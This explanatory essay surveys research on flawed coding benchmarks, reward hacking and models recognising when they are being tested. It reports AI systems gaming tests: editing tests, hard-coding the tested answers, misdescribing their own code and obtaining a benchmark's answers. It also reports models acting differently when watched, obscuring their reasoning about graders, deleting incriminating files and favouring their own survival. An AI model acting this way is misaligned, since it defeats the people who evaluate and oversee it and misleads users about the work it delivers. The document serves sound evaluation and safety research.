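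In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests to find cases where the original tests were too lenient. They ran the new tests on the developers' fix and on agents' patches, and two of the researchers investigated any differences in the results. One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test covered only data with gaps in both x and y, so one agent's patch passed even though it stopped with an error when only x had a gap.

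They found that 26 of the 500 tasks had inadequate tests, and that 92 of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks were wrong. They also found that the program that read the test results from a log file got some test names wrong, for instance when an entry ran over two lines. After fixing the program, they counted 169 wrong patches that had passed in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version.

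Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched harder for gaps in the tests. They had a language model write tests for the lines of code that each fix affected. The model then wrote patches that were wrong but still passed, and further tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 leading agents, or about 20 per cent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which dropped it to fifth place. The *UTBoost* tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so finding few faults in one round of extra testing is weak evidence that few exist.

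Stricter tests can also reject good patches. The researchers found 53 tasks where their new tests required details of the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests. Excluding those tasks entirely lowers the rejected share to 15 per cent. Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In the paper's main example, 25 patches fail because they do not convert a database password to text, which matters only if somebody supplies a password in another form, such as a number. The paper's summary of the request doesn't mention such passwords.

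SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult successor to SWE-bench, did not have better tests. Strengthening the tests on a sample of its tasks lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs.

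The auditors found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks they examined. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function with a name that the description never mentions. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that nobody had asked for. Even if the 362 unaudited tasks were all sound, about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark would be faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated the share at 5 to 10 per cent. Its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labelled "Flawed".

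Tests that reject correct patches should make scores too low, but they also give an advantage to a model that has memorized the original fix, because it may reproduce details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the statement that this parameter had probably been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

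OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This is good evidence of contamination, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points it added to any model's score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where leading models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the Pro tasks are broken. If so, at least roughly 10 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks, since the sound ones could supply only 70. Some of the patches that passed those broken tasks may be correct. But for 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, human reviewers judged the main fault to be tests that let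 incomplete fixes through.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

In a real project, a patch has to pass the tests, and a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, has to agree to add it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these two standards. METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

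The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which their projects had accepted, and approved only 68 per cent. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model whose patches were approved 34 per cent of the time would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass those tests.

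Maintainers rejected some of the patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but they rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result does not mean that half of the passes were false. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may be out of date.

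METR found little sign of the overly strict tests that OpenAI reported. The maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found wrongly rejected patches for only one task. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed, and those tasks are the most likely to have overly strict tests.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

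A wrong patch that passes may be an honest mistake or an attempt to satisfy the tests by any means. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the two by changing the tests to contradict the instructions, which makes the tasks impossible. For example, the instructions might ask for the usual leap-year rule while a test requires the function to answer "yes" for 2023. The researchers told the models that the instructions took priority, that they must not alter the tests, and that they should stop and report any test that was wrong. A model that follows these instructions scores zero, so every pass is a violation.

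GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which researchers had changed one expected value in the tests, and 54 per cent when they instead added a test that directly contradicted an existing one. It passed only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained programming problems with one changed value. To pass, some models mostly edited the tests, while others more often wrote code that recognised the tested cases.

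Small changes to the set-up made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of impossible tasks passed, all with contradictory pairs of tests.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, short problems | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
| An option to stop and call for a person, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
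| An option to stop and call for a person, SWE-bench | o3 | 49 | 12 |

The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Letting models submit several times, and reporting the failed tests after each attempt, raised the average across models from 33 to 38 per cent.

These rates show that a model can write code to pass the tests instead of doing what the user wants, even when the instructions state it plainly. They do not estimate how often models would violate instructions in ordinary work, where they can usually pass by doing the task.

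### When the test becomes the target

The vehicle detector's developer trained it on labelled photographs and then ran the acceptance test, so the test did not affect what the detector learned. Coding agents often learn from tests directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, tests grade the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that passed. Reward hacking is researchers' term for when a model gets the reward without doing the intended task.

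A simplified version of this training keeps the attempts that pass and teaches the model to imitate them. Suppose that on an easy task, 90 per cent of attempts solve the problem and 1 per cent pass by aiming at the tests. About 99 per cent of the examples the model then imitates are real solutions. On a hard task, perhaps 2 per cent of attempts solve the problem and 5 per cent aim at the tests. The share of real solutions among the examples is then

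2 / (2 + 5) ≈ 29 per cent

A model that learned to imitate these examples would pass the hard task nearly every time, but about 71 per cent of its passes would be false. A fixed classifier may pick up a shortcut because its photographs happen to contain one. Here, if the model happens to exploit a weakness in the tests, training reinforces that behaviour, and the rising score looks like progress.

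Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found behaviour that fits this account. Gui gave recent coding models 20 hard tasks, three runs each, after removing the developers' fixes and blocking the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the missing fix, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes this to training in environments where the answer had leaked, which is plausible, but the study did not compare models trained with and without such leaks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which small models train on a flawed grader's verdicts while a strict grader, not used in training, checks the same programs.

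An agent can also fit its code to the tests without any further training, just by revising the code until they pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. For a database, the tests that the agent could see checked each command separately, and the hidden tests combined commands. The measure is

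gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests was larger for weaker models and for larger programs. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. Instead of a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their answers.

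A conscientious programmer whose commands work separately but not together would also produce this gap, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating all of it as reward hacking. The cause matters little to a buyer, because the database fails either way.

### Hidden tests, extra tests and reviewers

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from writing code for particular test cases. In *ImpossibleBench*, it cut the pass rate on impossible tasks to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance and stopped the models from editing the tests, but it didn't stop them from writing code for particular test cases. Hiding the tests also doesn't make weak tests stronger or prevent models from reproducing fixes they have memorized. SWE-bench always hid its tests from the agents and had both problems.

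Language models can write extra tests cheaply. *UTBoost* cost about $1.60 per task and *SWE-ABS* about $5 for each task whose tests it strengthened, not counting the researchers' time. But both methods compare patches with a fix already known to be right. A buyer of new software has no such fix, so somebody has to work out the correct answers for the extra tests.

Human reviewers can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for, as METR's maintainers did. But reviewers are slow, and they are also inconsistent. The same maintainers rejected a third of the fixes that their projects had accepted. Zhao and colleagues note that agents on long tasks now write more code than any developer can review. Using another language model as the reviewer helps only partly. In *ImpossibleBench*, model reviewers caught 86 to 89 per cent of violations on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench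 tasks.

### Proof as an acceptance test

Tests check a program on one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover every input at once. For the leap-year function f, the statement to prove is

for every year y: f(y) = "yes" exactly when 4 divides y, and either 100 does not divide y or 400 does

Lean, the language used for the mathematical proofs, can also check proofs about programs. Such a proof doesn't rely on particular test cases, so there are none to write special code for. Nobody could prove that the program that lists two years, or the one that checks only divisibility by 4, is correct for every year.

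The checker certifies only the statement it was given. If the person who wrote the statement forgot the leap-year rule for centuries, they would write "f(y) = 'yes' exactly when 4 divides y". The checker would then accept a proof that a wrong program satisfies the statement, and no valid proof would exist for the correct program. A commenter on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) similarly points out that formal verification establishes that a program does what somebody wrote down, which may not be what they needed.

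Mathematicians have to read the formal statement for the same reason. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the company Axiom has a model translate a problem from ordinary language into Lean before proving it. Lean's check would not catch an error in the translation. If the same model writes both the statement and the proof, and training rewards it for proofs that pass, it could learn to write statements that are easy to prove.

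Writing the proofs is becoming much easier. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a Lean proof, at a stated total computing cost of about $2,000. In his talk *Lean*, the language's creator, de Moura, quotes a researcher who says that proofs about programs now "enjoy a high degree of automation". Cheaper proofs should also make it easier to try out a statement and correct it. Proof suits a leap-year function or an encryption routine, where a short statement can capture everything that matters. It is harder to see what statement would capture "the web page is easy to use", or the code style that METR's maintainers cared about.

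### Results for models of late 2026

Newer models game the tests less often, at least where researchers have set out to catch them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), for example, plants loopholes in 89 coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation. The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be compared.

| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
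|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0 | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5 |
| The same, with a warning in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5 | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0 |
| Tasks with planted loopholes | Claude Opus 5.5: about 30 | Claude Fable 5.2: about 10 |
| Going beyond the authorised target on difficult or impossible tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48 | GPT-6 Astra: 0 |

The first two rows come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluation from April 2026, and the last comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's test measured whether a model stayed within its permissions, which is related to but different from aiming at the tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that also found the two companies' newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

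The figures for Fable 5.2 come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). They are based on a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Most of the tasks produced almost no violations. In some of the remaining runs, the numbers in the model's description of its solution differed slightly from those in its code, and peralice at first thought the grader's alarms were false. A reviewer who read only the description would have approved the work.

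The improvement may also be narrower than it appears in the table. Fable 5.2 still exploited a weak grader on an ordinary benchmark task, where nobody had planted a loophole, and peralice has the impression that it does so about as often as Opus 5.5. On one task with a planted loophole, Fable 5.2's rate of exploiting it fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark.

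## Language models that recognise when they are being tested

The sentence about a benchmark made Fable 5.2 exploit a loophole less often, but it made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. In peralice's measurements, Fable 5.1 exploited the loophole 57 per cent of the time without the sentence and 53 per cent with it. A sign of being tested seems to have affected Fable 5.2 as darkness affected the vehicle detector, except that the test itself provides this cue.

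Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not it then acts differently. If it does act differently, more tests will not help, because the model will behave well in any new question or scenario that still looks like a test.

A little algebra separates the conditions for this. Suppose a model takes a share r of test cases and a share s of real cases for tests. It misbehaves at a rate m_test when it thinks it is being tested and m_real when it does not. Then

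misbehaviour in use − misbehaviour in tests = (r − s) × (m_real − m_test)

A model might recognise every test but also mistake 5 per cent of real cases for tests. If it misbehaves in 5 per cent of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests, testing will find no misbehaviour, but users will encounter it in 4.75 per cent of real cases. The gap disappears if the model cannot tell tests from real cases, or if it behaves the same way in both. This calculation assumes that test cases would prompt misbehaviour as often as real ones if the model took them to be real, which is often untrue.

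Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that a model can distinguish tests from use, that its output identifies tests as tests, and that detecting a test changes its behaviour. Only the first and third appear in the formula. The second is the easiest to count, and developers report it most often.

### Whether models can tell

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models did this well above chance in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025).

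Recognising an ordinary test can be very easy for a language model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts from six groups of tests, including SWE-bench and a mathematics competition. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

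A model that correctly says whether it is being tested may have considered the question only because it was asked, so researchers have also looked for a signal in models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared this activity in six open models on pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In every model, the difference in activity helped to separate test questions from real users' messages, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But test questions also differ from users' messages in subject and style, which may explain some of the separation.

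### What models mention

Developers publish a system card describing how they tested each major model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reported that in about 13 per cent of its automated audits, where another model acts out a scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused or remarked that something looked like a test. In one clumsy test of flattery, it objected that real people don't reverse their opinions three times in a row. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the nonprofit Apollo Research, both outside groups, also counted such remarks.

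Later cards use other measures. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigating model examined internal signals and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a score of 6 or more means the signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice.

| Model | Counted by | What counted | Rate | Other models, same measure |
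|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Refusal or remark about a test | 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Unprompted mention | 16.6% | Sonnet 4: 3.5%; Opus 4.1: 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Unambiguous mention | 58% | Opus 4.1: 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | Unprompted mention | 2.3% | Opus 4.5: 11.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Internal signal linked to a choice | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

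The first three rows describe versions of one model, so a rate means little without its scenarios and definition. Comparisons within a row are safer, but even there, how often a model mentions tests is a poor guide to how well it can identify them. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests nearly five times as often as Sonnet 4, yet AISI found it no better than earlier models at identifying them when asked. Donnelly and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time when AISI asked afterwards, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, even though its unprompted mentions fell by almost four-fifths.

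Counting how often a model mentions being tested can overstate how often it recognises a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) counted a mention even when the model raised the possibility of a test and then reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more remarks about tests than Opus 4.6, but a summary of its system card, *Evaluation Awareness*, attributes the increase more to extra refusals and how the model phrased them than to a change in its reasoning.

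Evaluators can also miss signs that a model recognises a test. Souly and colleagues recorded no mentions of testing from GPT-5, but they could not see its reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how o3 came to use odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, which reviewers spotted only after much reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning.

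The o3 study also provides the best evidence of where such remarks come from. During training on capability tasks, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) in which o3's output mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. Between the end of this training and release, reasoning about graders and oversight in one scenario about falsifying a log fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and bad actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down bad reasons.

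Models from several developers mention that they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within months. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it too often talked about being tested.

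Internal signals are an alternative to relying on a model's mentions of tests, but they did badly in the one trial where researchers knew the right answer. As in the audits with planted aims, Donnelly and colleagues built a model for the purpose, training it to print "§" whenever it took a prompt for a test and never to discuss tests in its reasoning. They then applied ten linear probes (simple classifiers of internal activity), an activation oracle and a method that translates internal activity into words. None consistently beat chance at predicting when the model would print the sign. The trial covers mainly one kind of recognition, since the model printed the sign on 99.7 per cent of questions from a multiple-choice exam but on only 5 per cent of a set of harmful requests. Heidari and colleagues similarly found that, in ordinary models, the strength of the internal signal on a prompt was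 almost no help in predicting whether the model would mention a test.

These results are a reason for caution about the 43 per cent figure for Mythos 5.2, although Anthropic used a different method. Cheema mainly criticises the figure for showing neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model that becomes more careful in 43 per cent of audits and one that plays along with a fiction in 43 per cent would get the same score.

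### Weakening the signal inside the model

To measure the effect, Anthropic's researchers intervened in Sonnet 4.5 directly. They gave it two sentences, one about an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and one about an AI simply having a conversation. A model's internal activity at each word is a long list of numbers, so they could subtract one list from the other. The difference, v, should represent "this is a test". While the model worked through a scenario, they then removed some of it from the activity h at every word:

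h′ = h − α × v

They chose the strength α by trial and error, because a small value changes nothing and a large one produces nonsense. They tried 14 directions, four from pairs of sentences and ten from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

Weakening the signal inside the model is a counterfactual probe. It leaves every word of the scenario unchanged, just as erasing a chest tube from an X-ray leaves the lung unchanged. If the model's behaviour depends on recognising the test, that behaviour should change. Rewriting the scenario to look more realistic would also alter the words, and perhaps the temptation it presents.

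The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model did something seriously wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The column for the weakened signal gives the highest rate that any direction produced.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unaltered | Bad actions, unaltered | Bad actions, signal weakened | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to act out of self-interest (100) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
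| Chances to sabotage research (50) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The rate of 8 or 9 per cent is the highest from 14 attempts, so it exaggerates the typical effect. Most directions gave rates of 5 per cent or less, and many gave zero. However, ten random features of the same strength produced no bad actions in the first set of scenarios, so the damage from any strong push does not fully explain the results. This control is weaker for the four sentence-pair directions, because the researchers had not matched their strength to that of the random features.

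An earlier snapshot of the model reacted more strongly and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the first set of scenarios. In longer automated audits, weakening the signal made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but not more willing to pursue harmful aims of its own. In one audit, the model trained a classifier on private data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was breaking the policy.

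The intervention may change more than the model's recognition of tests. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that normally comes first. It may have treated the situation as real, or its reasoning may have been worse. A direction may also combine several things, so altering it could weaken the model's sense of what is fake or suspicious and make it easier to mislead in general, including in real use. Anthropic thought it less likely that the directions directly encoded good behaviour, since none of the sentences mentioned it, but could not rule this out.

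The researchers therefore also looked for the effect without intervening, in 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that did not mention a test, a stronger signal correlated weakly with better behaviour. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, which seems right. Recognising a test could simply prompt a model to apply its principles, without any plan to deceive. Even the weakened model behaved better than Sonnet 4 in these scenarios, so much of the improvement was probably real.

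*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on the open model Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Weakening the test signal in the model hardly changed how often it favoured its own survival, but strengthening the signal cut the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. The unaltered model used words about testing in only 0.8 per cent of its answers, so perhaps it seldom took the questions for a test and there was little signal to weaken.

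### Telling a model that it is being tested

An easier experiment is to tell the model in the prompt that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost all the models then mentioned the test more and showed less bias. However, this experiment only shows how models behave when told about a test, and they may never suspect one on their own.

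Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They compared how agents on long tasks respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for had a large effect, and a false statement of its purpose moved the success rate in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

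Artificial scenarios can provoke bad behaviour as well as good. When they provoke bad behaviour, m_test is larger than m_real in the formula, and the tests make the models look worse than they are. According to the o3 study, a model may correctly identify a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following instructions whatever the consequences. In several of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 talked more about graders and rewards as training went on, while its rate of bad actions stayed high or rose.

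The two announcements may conflict less than they seem to. The note in *Value Leakage* and the sentence that changed Fable 5.2 both mentioned behaviour, which hinted at the purpose. But the same sentence hardly changed Fable 5.1, so the effect also depends on the model. Anthropic's 2026 system card reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

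A model that recognises a test can also undermine it more directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 identified a public benchmark and obtained its answers.

### Tests built from real use

Developers can also try to make tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model simulates the user and the computer system for the model under test. On its own, the auditing model often invented suspiciously convenient tools, so the team copied the tools and messages of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran ordinary tasks taken from their own staff's use of it.

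This worked for ordinary tasks. When shown one real transcript and one test transcript, most models picked out the test no better than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But the models still recognised tests that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. They often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive, which is a feature of the task rather than the staging. Such recognition may do no harm if real cases would look equally suspicious, because r and s would then be equally high, but this is hard to check for situations that have not yet arisen.

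Williams and colleagues built their tests from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model rather than staged scenarios. They removed identifying details, kept everything up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of these replays as tests, almost the same as the 5.4 per cent for real conversations. It showed awareness of an alignment test in its reasoning in 0.007 per cent of replays and 0.018 per cent of real conversations, compared with 26.8 per cent of a set of tests for covert misbehaviour.

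A realistic test is useful only if its results carry over to real use, which the developers could check here. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, they recorded forecasts of how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways. Across several releases, when a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast, of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, which they should be able to fix.

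Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the new model may open files or call services that the old one never touched. The researchers had a language model imitate the missing responses. When it had no other information, its imitations fooled another model 11.6 per cent of the time. When it had the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of similar calls and read-only access to some services, they fooled the other model 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

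Outside testers can't see private conversations, but they can replay public ones. When Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts from WildChat were still accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones.

Replays cannot cover the rarest failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays, and one that depends on an ability or tool the older model lacked may not appear at all. To test for such failures, developers still have to stage scenarios, which models are much more likely to recognise as tests.
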